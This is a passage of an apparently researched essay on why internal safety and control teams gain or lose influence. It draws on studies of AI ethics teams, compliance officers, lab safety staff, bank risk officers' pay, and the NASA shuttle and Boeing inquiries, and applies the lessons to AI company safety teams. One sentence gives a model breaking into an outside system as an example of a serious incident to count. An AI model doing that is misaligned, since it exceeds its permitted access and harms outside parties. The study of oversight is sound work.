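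More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Many describe the teams as understaffed. Practitioners also said they had to fit their reviews into product teams' schedules and budgets, which sometimes left time for only a superficial check.

A complaint that appears in three-quarters of studies may still be rare among workers. The 106 interview studies averaged 27 participants. If 5% of practitioners had this complaint, about 75% of studies that interviewed 27 randomly chosen people would include at least one who did. The true share is probably much higher, since Deng and colleagues call the lack of organisational support perhaps the most salient problem in the field. But most of the evidence is practitioners' own accounts, and only three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and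 ask about what they are doing.

These findings apply only partly to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their safety teams are so well known that product managers there almost certainly know about them. Many of their researchers also have more bargaining power than a social scientist who checks an advertising system for bias. However, the pressure to launch on time is much the same, and David Robinson's complaint about OpenAI closely resembles those in the interviews.

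### Compliance officers and symbolic compliance

Companies created the job of ethics and compliance officer largely because of outside pressure. Sampson, who did field research in the compliance industry, traces the job to US regulations, the enforcement of anti-bribery laws and corruption scandals. Treviño and colleagues (2014), in *Legitimating the legitimate*, studied these officers using grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing an existing one. Companies had recruited most of the officers to help answer outside doubts about corporate legitimacy. Inside the company, the officers then had to defend the legitimacy of their own jobs.

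In the University of Kansas' *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017), Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the researchers, said that some managers find ethical questions hard to talk about and easy to ignore. Officers also have trouble proving that they are succeeding. Den Nieuwenboer said that a rise in calls to an ethics programme could mean that the programme is working or that misconduct is increasing.

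AI safety teams have the same problem when they find more dangerous behaviour in each new model, because either the tests or the models may have changed. They can find out which by running the new tests on old models, but compliance officers cannot repeat an earlier year to make the same comparison.

Compliance officers may also have lost rank as the job became more common. Penman, who has worked in the field for more than 30 years, recalls in *Putting the E back in ethics and compliance* that early ethics officers reported to the chief executive, and says there are now several layers of management between them. This is one person's recollection, but OpenAI's head of safety also seems to have moved further from the chief executive.

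An officer with little influence can still be useful to a company. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil-rights laws that did not specify what compliance required. Many set up anti-discrimination offices and complaint procedures. Judges gradually accepted these as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked. Scholars call this symbolic compliance. It goes further than decoupling because the employers' own idea of compliance shapes the law.

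Chaves (2022) analysed how Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company, used a compliance programme to repair its legitimacy after a corruption scandal. The programme may still have been effective, since a company can want both a better reputation and less corruption.

The EU's Code of Practice for AI could also encourage symbolic compliance, because a company could appoint the executives the Code calls for and then ignore them. The European Commission could guard against this by asking for records of the decisions changed by the executive who monitors risk.

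### Software testers

Software testers often have the same education as developers and look for faults in what the developers have built, usually shortly before release. For *Understanding Software Testers in the Automotive Industry*, Pérez Rentería y Hernández and Marsden (2014) spent five months with a team in Germany that tested safety-critical software for cars. They interviewed six testers and four managers, then surveyed 11 testers. All of them had degrees in subjects such as electrical engineering or computer science, and nearly all had been at the company for at least seven years.

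The testers were motivated, but they often received their material late, with missing requirements and unrealistic deadlines. Testing was the last step before production and the carmaker's delivery date was fixed, so any delay in development reduced the time for testing. For example, if nine weeks were planned for development and three for testing, a two-week (22%) overrun in development would cut testing time by 67%.

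The study covered only one team, whose managers had asked for it because they were worried about relations between the testers and other staff. It still shows that good qualifications do not guarantee testers enough time. An AI safety researcher with the same doctorate as the people who build the model can also be left with one week for tests that need three.

*What Pakistani Computer Science and Software Engineering Students Think* reports that testing was less popular than other software jobs in a survey of 88 students. Students may not know what the work is like, though. In a 2013 study summarised by Pérez Rentería y Hernández and Marsden, Shah and Harrold observed testers at a large software company in India. Junior testers with good mentors did not regard testing as secondary work, and testers with both responsibility and power were more enthusiastic than those with responsibility alone.

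AI safety research has less of this image problem, since companies compete to hire its best researchers. Enforcement analysts may be closer to software testers in status.

### How a low-status team loses influence

These studies suggest a sequence in which a team with little status gradually loses the influence it has.

Anger over ethics advice often begins when product teams ask for it too late. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that early reviews went well because they could still affect a product's design. But product teams often asked for a review after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when the same advice meant a delay. One interviewee thought most of the anger would disappear if the teams talked earlier.

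The product team's targets make the delay look worse. A launch that is two weeks late or a fall in revenue is visible to everyone, but a harm that never happened does not appear in any report. James (a pseudonym), a doctoral student, interned at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove that.

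Staff who cannot insist on changes have to rely on goodwill. One woman said she needed engineers' help but could not message them too often. Ethics staff put more effort into product teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones, though those teams may have needed the most attention. Reorganisations can also destroy relationships that took months to build; James had three bosses in a three-month internship.

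Ambitious people notice this and choose other work. The staff who remain have more to do, and their reviews risk turning into box-ticking. Shallow reviews seldom improve a product, so product teams have less reason to ask for another. Academics had repeatedly criticised one part of a large technology company for racial bias in its algorithms. A director there told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that a small team could not keep auditing every product.

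None of these studies of technology staff followed a single team through the whole sequence. The last step is the least certain, because a director may ignore a fairness team for reasons unrelated to the quality of its earlier reviews.

Some AI safety staff are protected from parts of this sequence. OpenAI's framework requires test results from certain staff, so executives cannot simply stop consulting them, though they can still give them too little time.

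Having the same training as the people who build models makes safety researchers harder to dismiss as outsiders, but it also means that a researcher who feels ignored might move to a capabilities team within weeks.

### Safety staff who did the dirty work

A low-status team can also gain influence. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two safety groups at an American university over about two years, using observation and 61 interviews. Biosafety officers oversaw materials such as viruses and toxins, and health physicists oversaw radioactive materials. The groups had similar qualifications, legal duties and formal powers, and the comparison covers the 71 laboratories that both supervised.

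The biosafety officers concentrated on giving expert advice. They read scientific journals to keep up with the laboratories' research, but left waste collection and emergency cleaning to contractors and other staff. They generally visited a laboratory only for annual inspections and training. The radiation staff did all the work themselves, including collecting waste and wiping floors to check for contamination, so they were in each laboratory two or three times a month.

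The radiation staff also did favours that had little to do with radiation. The most senior member climbed into a vent room to change dirty exhaust filters, which saved several laboratories from waiting days for a contractor. They lent their own laboratory to a demanding professor whose building was under renovation. He was grateful and passed on useful information about his department and others. A biosafety officer, by contrast, spent 90 minutes explaining the requirements for a new research institute and left its laboratory manager with a list of 19 things to do.

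Both groups told researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, which was a nuisance for people carrying equipment and chemicals. The radiation staff listened to the complaints, sympathised, and came back over the next few days to check the doors. Complaints about the biosafety officers' rule reached managers instead. When the managers learned that no law required the rule, the university dropped it.

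| | Biosafety officers | Radiation staff |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints from researchers | 13 | 7 |
| Complaints that reached managers | 11 | 0 |
| Result | Lost control of several core tasks | Kept their tasks and gained another |

The university was already trying to move safety work from specialists to its academic departments, and the complaints gave managers a reason to step in. They made the biosafety officers write down their procedures, then gave departments much of the responsibility. The radiation staff, who had already gained influence, agreed to take over the disposal of contaminated needles and broken glass in return for more staff and money.

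The biosafety officers expected their scientific knowledge to give them authority and wanted researchers to treat them as peers, but neither happened. AI safety researchers who rely on their credentials may have the same problem, although the comparison is limited because the officers knew the laboratories' science mostly from documents. In Lab Manager's *From the bench to biosafety*, a researcher who moved into safety recalls that colleagues trusted the new officer's requests to be practical. An AI safety researcher who has recently trained large models is probably in a similar position.

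At an AI company, the equivalent of collecting waste might be repairing the software that model-builders use for tests, or cleaning a dataset nobody else wants to clean. Safety staff who did this work would learn which teams were under pressure and cutting corners. One of the radiation staff watched laboratories more closely when they were about to publish, because they made mistakes then. Google DeepMind's safety researchers who work with the Gemini teams have similar opportunities.

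However, such work takes time away from research, and being close to colleagues makes it harder to oppose them. Compliance officers feel a related conflict. In *Growth through ethical identity work*, den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews in which officers described tensions that pulled them towards either a personal or an impersonal way of dealing with others.

The radiation staff also corrected many mistakes privately, without formally recording them. This spared researchers embarrassment and encouraged cooperation, but at an AI company it could keep executives and directors from noticing a recurring fault. Huising studied compliance and complaints, so it is unclear whether the radiation staff's laboratories had fewer accidents.

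The radiation staff also had some formal authority, because laboratories needed a licence to use radioactive material and the staff helped them get it. Their menial work made that authority effective, but the work might have achieved less without the licence requirement. The contrast between the two groups is striking, but it comes from a single university.

### Persuasion without formal power

Workplace-safety managers often have to persuade people they cannot command. *In Their Profession's Service* (Daudigeos, 2013) showed how such managers gained influence at a multinational company without formal power. *How do safety professionals' influence managers within organizations?* (Madigan, Johnstone and colleagues, 2021) examined specific attempts to change managers' minds. Thirty experienced safety professionals in Australia and New Zealand described 35 attempts that succeeded and 32 that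 met resistance. The researchers were collecting examples of both, so these counts do not show how often such attempts succeed.

The professionals used ten tactics. The most common and effective was rational persuasion (facts and reasoned argument), which they usually tried first. If it failed, they tended to recruit allies or appeal to rules and authority ("legitimating"). Preparation and good relationships also helped.

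*Influencing organizational decision-makers* reports a survey of 385 workplace-safety professionals with partly similar results. Respondents who used rational persuasion and appealed to managers' values tended to report more influence, while those who used legitimating tactics (justifying a request by citing rules or authority) or offered something in exchange tended to report less.

Madigan and colleagues found that people often turn to rules after a manager has already resisted. Citing the rules may therefore be common in hard cases, so an association with poor results would not show that it reduces a safety team's influence.

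The finding on exchange seems to contradict Huising's study, in which radiation staff gained a great deal by doing favours. Those favours may have worked because the staff helped first and did not ask for anything in return. A manager may respond differently to a safety officer who proposes a deal in the middle of an argument.

These studies rely on what safety professionals remember and how they judge their own success. A manager might say that an argument changed nothing because the decision had already been made. Workplace-safety managers can also often point to known injuries, whereas AI safety researchers who worry about a future model may have only experiments and forecasts. Rational persuasion should therefore work best for staff who test current models and can show executives what went wrong.

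Recruiting allies may be easier at an AI company, where many engineers understand the technical argument and some share the concern. The OpenAI employees who signed the petition on pacing AI development used this tactic on a large scale.

### Formal roles and outside rules

Ethics work in technology companies has also become more established since the early studies. In the research reviewed by Deng and colleagues, it was at first often improvised by a few enthusiasts. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, regular procedures for testing fairness, and oversight committees. At some companies, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets, so spending time on it no longer hurts their careers.

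Comparing studies that recruited different people could make progress look greater than it was. One researcher avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners reported that the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important. This is good evidence that attitudes changed, but many practitioners in recent studies still say their teams have far fewer staff than the teams developing AI.

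A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies with compulsory reviews. Product teams had to assess a product's likely effects at the start of development, and a committee had to approve it if the use was sensitive. Most interviewees who described such a process liked it. Under compulsory review, product managers cannot wait until the last week to ask for advice, and ethics staff depend less on their goodwill.

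Laws can give ethics staff a similar advantage. Practitioners in many studies said they used the risk of breaking a regulation to win support from managers. Customer demand sometimes helped too, as when work on explaining AI decisions gained support once buyers asked for it. Managers accept both arguments more easily than a general appeal to ethics, but these arguments may encourage a company to do only what a regulator or customer can see.

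Four of the 161 studies compared how practitioners ranked concerns, and privacy came first in all four. Their rankings of fairness and transparency differed. Deng and colleagues link privacy's high ranking to existing privacy laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the EU enforces its newer rules on serious AI risks, safety teams could gain similar support from managers who have never taken much interest in their research.

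## Statistical studies of risk managers' pay in banks

Banks publish their losses and sometimes their risk managers' pay, so researchers can test statistically whether more powerful risk managers prevent harm. Interviews can explain how control staff win or lose arguments, but they rarely show whether winning prevented any harm. In two American studies that measured risk managers' power partly by their pay, banks with more powerful risk managers did better around the 2008 financial crisis. The evidence that the pay itself made a difference is much weaker.

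### The chief risk officer

A chief risk officer is the executive in charge of risk across a whole bank. In May 2008 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, explained why someone needs to look at a bank's risk as a whole. Managers at some firms knew about the subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) on their own books but had missed further exposure through off-balance-sheet vehicles, complex securities and other firms that owed them money. Such a bank could be in danger even when each of its parts looked safe.

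The officer also has to restrain colleagues. A trader who in effect insures other firms against a rare disaster collects fees and bonuses every year until the disaster happens, by which time the trader has spent the bonuses. Economists call the danger of rare, very large losses tail risk.

US-listed companies generally have to disclose the pay of only their five highest-paid executives, so researchers can see a risk officer's pay only when it is among the bank's highest. They therefore have to guess what less powerful risk officers earn.

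### An index of risk management

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which are companies that own one or more banks. Together they held 78% of the assets of the US banking system at the end of 2007. The researchers went through annual reports and other filings by hand to score each company's risk management for every year from 1994 to 2009. Their index combines six items:

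- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether that person is among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, divided by the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in finance
- whether that committee meets more often than the average one.

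The fourth item is meant to measure power. The researchers left out the risk officer's shares and options because an officer with a lot of them might not want to restrain risky but profitable trading. They combined the items with principal component analysis, a method that gives the most weight to items that tend to rise and fall together. This avoids relying on anyone's opinion about which items matter, but the weights don't show which items prevent losses.

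The risk officer's pay averaged 31% of the chief executive's, but most of the ratios behind that average use another executive's pay as a substitute. The risk officer was among the five best-paid executives in only 20.5% of the annual observations. When the officer was not among the five, Ellul and Yerramilli took the fifth executive's pay as a percentage of the chief executive's and subtracted one percentage point. When the bank had no risk officer, they used the finance chief's pay if it was public and the fifth executive's if it was not.

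Suppose a chief executive earns $10 million and the fifth executive $2.5 million. The study would record a ratio of 24% for the risk officer, even if the officer earned only $600,000, or 6% of the chief executive's pay. The researchers argue that such errors make weak officers look stronger, which makes it harder to find a link between the index and risk. That argument is reasonable, but this method also means that much of the variation in the ratio comes from other executives' pay.

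In 1994, 40% of the banks had a risk officer, compared with 97% in 2007. Yet the average ratio of risk officers' pay to chief executives' pay fell from 34.8% in 2003 to 25.8% in 2007, just before the crisis. Risk officers may have lost standing during the boom, or chief executives' pay may have risen faster than everyone else's.

### Losses in the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's average index score for 2005 and 2006 to see which banks coped best in 2007 and 2008. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days.

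Banks with higher scores had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. The paper reports effects for a difference of one standard deviation in the index, which is a typical difference between banks and a little less than the gap between Wachovia (0.83) and Colonial BancGroup (0.53). A bank that scored higher by that much had:

- a return on assets 89% higher, relative to the average for those two years
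- an annual share return 42% better, measured in the same way
- tail risk 11% lower.

The first figure looks very large because the average bank was earning so little. In absolute terms, the paper's estimates imply a difference of about half a percentage point in return on assets, 9 percentage points in the year's share return and 0.8 percentage points in the average fall on the worst days. Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects because a comparison between banks cannot account for every difference between them.

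Individual scores predicted failure only roughly. Corus Bankshares had the lowest score (0.14), and its bank failed in 2009, but TCF Financial survived with a score of 0.23. Wachovia had an above-average score, yet it was in such trouble by late 2008 that it agreed to be sold to Wells Fargo, which had the highest score (1.27).

Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 5% to 13% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. The unadjusted correlation was close to zero (-0.03). Large banks had both stronger risk management and higher tail risk, so the link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for size and other differences.

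Banks with higher scores also had better share returns during the crisis, but the link was not clear in other years. If shareholders see no benefit from strong controls in ordinary times, they have little reason to press for them before a disaster. Investors in AI companies may view safety teams the same way.

The results changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with high scores held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. In the final version, neither link was statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding far more of both. The change matters because avoiding those assets was the most obvious way for a strong risk officer to protect a bank.

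The estimated effect on tail risk also shrank. In the first version, the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and estimated the effect at 0.62 standard deviations. The corresponding estimate in the final version works out to about 0.19, but the researchers had changed how they measured tail risk and covered more years.

### The risk officer's pay on its own

The index combines pay with rank and board oversight, so a strong result for the index doesn't necessarily reflect pay. Ellul and Yerramilli tested the pay ratio separately from board oversight (the two items about the risk committee) in the *Internet Appendix for “Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk”* (2012).

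| Outcome in 2007–2008 | Whole index | Risk officer's relative pay | Board oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | Higher | Higher | No clear link |
| Bad loans | Lower | No clear link | Lower |
| Share return | Higher | No clear link | Higher |
| Tail risk | Lower | No clear link | Lower, but only weakly significant |

Banks that paid their risk officers more tended to have higher profits. A pay ratio 12 percentage points higher was associated with a return on assets about 0.4 percentage points higher. But bad loans and tail risk, the outcomes closest to a risk officer's job, were more clearly linked to board oversight than to pay.

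The estimates for relative pay pointed towards fewer bad loans and lower tail risk, but they were too imprecise to rule out chance, which is expected when most of the pay figures are substitutes. The lack of a clear link therefore does not show that pay had no effect. Over the longer period, higher relative pay went with slightly lower tail risk. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself, the estimate hardly changed, from -0.016 to -0.015, but its margin of error grew and the result was no longer significant.

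For AI companies, the study is therefore better evidence for an informed and active board committee than for a highly paid head of safety. *Risk governance*, a later study of US bank holding companies, also found its strong association with performance and tail risk in board-level practices for deciding how much risk a bank should take.

### Risk managers' pay and mortgage defaults

*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied subprime mortgages that lenders made to sell to investors. A lender who will soon sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it, so a strong risk manager could make a difference. Defaults also measure that manager's work more directly than share prices, which depend on many other things.

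The study measured power by the risk manager's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. Ellul and Yerramilli report that lenders where that share was larger had lower mortgage default rates. Their summary of the study gives no effect size, and elsewhere in their paper they describe the measure as capturing the power of the chief financial officer. If the second description is right, the finding is weaker evidence about control functions, because a finance chief may have little to do with checking loans.

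Both studies use relative pay, which can change even when the risk manager's own pay doesn't. Suppose a bank's chief executive earns $10 million, its risk manager earns $1 million, and three other executives earn $9 million in total. The risk manager's pay is 5% of the five executives' total and 10% of the chief executive's. If the chief executive's pay doubles, those figures fall to 3.3% and 5%, though the risk manager may have as much influence as before. Banks that gave their chief executives huge rewards for taking risks would then seem to have weak risk managers, even if the rewards alone caused the damage.

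Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. This is a reason not to assume that outside rules will strengthen AI safety teams, though mortgage regulation in those years had different aims and faults.

### Whether strong risk management made banks safer

Cautious banks may both pay their risk officers well and take fewer risks. In that case, raising the risk officer's salary at a reckless bank would not make the bank more cautious. Causation could also run from risk to pay, if banks that plan to take large risks hire strong risk officers to manage them. Strong controls would then look less effective than they are, because they would be most common at the riskiest banks.

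Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of each pattern after Russia's financial crisis of 1998, which hurt many American banks. The worst-hit banks' scores for their controls stayed lower than those of similar banks for the next decade and rose no faster. If banks chose their controls to suit their risks, the worst-hit ones should have strengthened theirs most. The finding suggests instead that banks have lasting habits which affect both their controls and their losses, as the sceptical explanation requires.

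The researchers then tried to remove the effect of those habits. Their simplest method compared each bank with itself in different years, since a permanently cautious culture cannot explain why the same bank's risk changes. Tail risk was still lower in the years after a bank's score rose. But they repeated this test in the appendix with two slightly different versions of the index, one that kept the weights of the six items fixed over time and one that added a seventh item. Both estimates were about half as large, and neither was statistically significant.

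A bank's habits can also change, for example when it appoints a new chief executive. *Bank CEO Materialism, Corporate Culture and Risk* (Bushman, Davidson and colleagues, 2016) used a similar index and found weaker risk management at banks run by chief executives classed as materialistic. The share of banks with such leaders rose between 1994 and 2004. A new chief executive who likes risk could weaken the risk officer and approve riskier lending in the same year. Comparing the bank with its own past would then make the weakening of the risk officer look like the cause of the riskier lending.

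To deal with changes like this, Ellul and Yerramilli used an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects a bank's controls but should have no other connection with its later risk. They chose the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, because those banks' decisions could not reflect the culture of the bank being studied. Banks whose peers had strengthened their controls tended to have stronger controls themselves and lower tail risk later.

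This is the best evidence in the paper that strong controls reduce risk, but the result for tail risk was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The method also works only if similar banks had nothing else in common that affected their later risk. That is doubtful because a 1999 law allowed banks into new kinds of business, and banks of similar size may have responded in similar ways.

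Another test allowed a bank's past risk to influence its present risk, and its estimate was more than four times as large as the one from comparing each bank with itself. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot entirely explain their results.

A change that banks did not choose would allow a cleaner test. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk* uses the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law passed after the crisis, which required large banks to have a board risk committee and a chief risk officer. The law allows a test of the effect of having a risk officer, but not of paying one well. According to the study, banks might also comply but treat the new posts as a nuisance, which would be decoupling. A bank that appoints an officer unwillingly may give that person little power.

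### When risk officers encouraged risk

By contrast, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that appointing risk officers contributed to a sharp rise in banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives. Many banks had appointed these officers around 2000 in response to new rules on risk-taking.

Many of the new officers saw their job as getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, rather than keeping risk low, and derivatives were a way to do that. Pernell said in an American Sociological Association release that they saw derivatives as tools for taking a bank right up to its permitted limit, with less margin for error. Other managers may have become less careful because they thought somebody else was now looking after risk.

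This study and Ellul and Yerramilli's conflict less than they seem to. This one examines the appointment of a risk officer, while theirs examines the strength of the whole system around that person. They also measure different outcomes, since a bank can hold many derivatives without losing money on them. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, banks with above-average scores held derivatives for trading with a face value of 1.8 times their assets, compared with 0.3 times at the other banks. Much of that gap is due to the banks' size, but it does not suggest that risk officers kept banks away from derivatives.

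At an AI company, a head of safety might similarly focus on finding the fastest release schedule the company's framework allows. Higher pay and rank would then give more power to someone who was not trying to slow anything down. Engineers might also test their own work less carefully if they expected a well-funded safety team to catch their mistakes.

### The 2009 pay principle

Regulators acted before most of this research appeared. In April 2009, the Financial Stability Forum, an international group of financial authorities, issued its *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices*, which the leaders of the G20 countries endorsed. The Forum, which became the Financial Stability Board that month, blamed the crisis partly on bonuses that rewarded short-term profits without enough regard for long-term risk.

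Under the third principle in the text published by the Financial Stability Board, staff in financial and risk control "must be independent, have appropriate authority" and be paid independently of the business areas they oversee and in keeping with their role. Suppose a risk officer's bonus is 0.5% of a trading desk's profits. Blocking a trade expected to earn $40 million would cost the officer $200,000, whereas a bonus based on the quality of the officer's own work would not fall.

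The principle also rules out paying control staff badly once their pay is no longer linked to profits, but it does not require them to be paid as much as traders. Under the first principle, the chief executive and other managers should not have primary control of the pay system, because an executive who sets the risk officer's bonus can punish objections without overruling them.

AI companies would have difficulty meeting the first half of the third principle, because much of their safety researchers' pay is in shares. Shares tie pay to a product less closely than a bonus based on its sales would, but at a company with only a few major products, a delayed launch could still lower the share price. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares out when they measured risk officers' pay because of the same concern.

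There is little evidence of what the principle achieved. The Financial Stability Board decided in September 2009 to review how countries were applying its pay rules. It found "significant progress" in writing the principles into national rules and some change in how major firms structured pay, as quoted by the law blog Corporate Law and Governance (2010). The review came too soon after the rules appeared to show whether they led banks to take fewer risks.

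In Ellul and Yerramilli's sample, the share of banks whose risk officer was among the five best-paid executives rose from 34% in 2008 to 44% in 2009. This is only weak evidence of change, because the crisis had just made risk managers more valuable to every bank, several banks had dropped out of the sample, and the share had also risen the year before. The average pay ratio, at 30.5%, was still below its 2003 level.

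### What a study of AI companies would need

Researchers would need several years of total pay figures for each company's head of safety, chief executive and head of research, with shares valued the same way. The filings AI companies have published so far do not provide this. Researchers would also need the actual figure for every head of safety, however low, to avoid the substitute figures that weaken the bank study. The board items would be easier to collect, since companies could publish how often their safety committees meet and which members have technical experience.

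Measuring outcomes would be harder. Share prices would not reflect most of the harm from a catastrophe, because it would fall on people who own no shares. A better measure would be the number of serious incidents, such as a model breaking into an outside system, defined the same way for all companies and adjusted for each model's capability and number of users. Outsiders would have to do some of the counting, because a strong safety team finds more incidents than a weak one.

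There are also very few AI companies. Ellul and Yerramilli had about 1,000 annual observations of 72 banks. To be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, a simple correlation must be about 0.23 with 72 companies and about 0.67 with the nine in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, before allowing for any differences between the companies.

One solution would be to study launches instead of companies. Six companies that each released eight models or major updates a year would provide 144 launches in three years. For each launch, researchers could record the rank and pay of the most senior safety person involved and of the product's leader, any delay the safety team asked for, whether the team got it, and what went wrong in the following six months. Launches by the same company are similar, so the 144 launches would provide less evidence than 144 independent cases, but comparing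 launches within each company would remove the effect of its permanent habits.

To separate the effect of a safety head's pay from the effect of a company's existing caution, the study would also need a change that companies did not choose, such as a law requiring developers above a certain size to have an independent head of safety. If there were enough developers just above and just below the threshold, researchers could compare the two groups before and after the law took effect. They would have to record pay before any incident, because a company may give its head of safety a large raise after a serious accident.

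## Accident and bank-failure inquiries on weak safety functions

Unlike statistics on bank losses, official inquiries can sometimes show what risk managers did when a dangerous decision was due, because investigators read internal documents and question the people involved. Inquiries into the losses of two space shuttles and the failure of the British bank HBOS, and an official review of the aircraft maker Boeing, found a similar weakness. Staff who checked other people's work depended on those people, or on managers close to them, for their budget, pay or next job.

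### Challenger and NASA's silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, was surprised that witnesses testified for many hours without mentioning NASA's safety staff. The night before the launch, NASA managers and engineers from the rocket's manufacturer, Thiokol, discussed by teleconference whether it was too cold to fly, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative.

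NASA had few safety staff. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, together about a third of a full-time job. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the booster rockets, the safety workforce shrank as the number of flights rose. Managers apparently believed that a shuttle in routine operation needed less checking.

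Safety staff at Marshall also lacked independence. Their director reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the shuttle hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight.

The Commission linked these weaknesses to the accident through a trend that nobody noticed. On the first nine shuttle flights, there was only one O-ring problem in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. A likely cause was that NASA had doubled the pressure of its leak tests on the joints, which sometimes blew holes in the protective putty and gave hot gas a path to the seals. Looking for such trends was a standard part of the safety staff's job. Wiley Bunn, who was in charge of reliability and quality at Marshall, said the trend would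 have been obvious if they had assembled the figures properly.

Safety staff caused some of the damage themselves. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson Space Center proposed a rule change that ended Marshall's duty to report flight-safety problems and trends to the shuttle programme's managers. He later said the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was operational. A separate budget for safety staff would not have prevented this mistake.

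The Commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident, which is weaker than saying that it would have. Thiokol's engineers objected to the launch the night before, and managers overruled them. Managers might also have overruled a safety officer on the same call, though an officer who had spotted the O-ring trend a year earlier would have had much longer to persuade people.

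### Columbia and the return of the weakness

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the investigators had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, very different from the one the Rogers Commission described after the 1986 Challenger accident. This time, safety staff were present in the groups that discussed the foam strike, but they were largely silent.

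The Columbia board blamed this partly on the safety staff's lack of their own resources. They could not carry out detailed analyses independently of the shuttle programme, so they had to either approve the engineers' conclusions or argue against people who almost always had more information.

NASA's safety experts got their money from the programmes they checked. Each programme "bought" safety services from the agency's centres, so its managers decided how much checking to pay for, and the experts' livelihoods depended on those managers. One official at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety matters, and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities.

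The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office, independent of the programmes, whose head would have direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created the office in July 1986, but its head had no such authority, and the centres' safety staff still depended on other budgets. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that NASA fund safety centrally, but NASA had still not done so when Columbia was lost.

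The reforms therefore changed the organisation chart more than they changed who paid for safety staff, and those staff had little protection when NASA came under pressure to save money. A 1996 contract moved much of the responsibility for shuttle safety to a private company, and NASA cut mandatory inspections by more than half. Experienced people left, and careers in safety lost prestige.

Outside oversight did not reliably catch the decline. In 1996, an advisory panel that Congress had created after a fatal fire in 1967 reviewed the new contract and found no unacceptable risks. Three years later, after several close calls, another team warned that NASA was treating past success as a reason to accept more risk. Foam had hit shuttles for years without destroying one, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem.

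OpenAI could repeat NASA's mistake if it moved its safety researchers out of the research division but let research executives keep control of the researchers' computing power. The researchers would report to a new manager but would still depend on the goodwill of the people whose models they tested.

### Pay and furlough ranking at Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some checks on new aircraft to authorised Boeing employees, called unit members, who can approve designs, witness tests and carry out inspections. Boeing pays them, but they must act independently of the company when they do this work.

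After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of these arrangements. The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024. The experts had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. Congress had not asked them to investigate particular accidents, so their findings do not show what caused the crashes.

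Boeing's unit was much better staffed than NASA's safety offices. It had more than 1,000 members, and the panel judged its current staff, facilities and support sufficient, although experienced people were leaving. Boeing offered incentive pay to attract and keep unit members. It had also separated the unit's management from the design engineers and the business divisions, which reduced opportunities for interference.

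The panel found that managers could still retaliate, "particularly with regards to salary and furlough ranking". A furlough ranking helps decide which employees a company sends home without pay when work is short. Some engineers in the unit said they had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. The company supervisor with authority over an engineer's pay and career also took part in the annual audit of the work done for the FAA.

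Comparing average pay would probably miss this kind of retaliation. Suppose a unit has 1,000 members who each earn $150,000 and normally get a 4% raise every year, but managers give only 1% a year to 20 members who have blocked designs. After five years those 20 earn about $157,700 each, compared with about $182,500 for their colleagues, but the unit's average salary is only about $500 (0.3%) lower than if everyone had received the normal raise. The other 980 members might still become more cautious about blocking designs if they heard about one or two of these cases.

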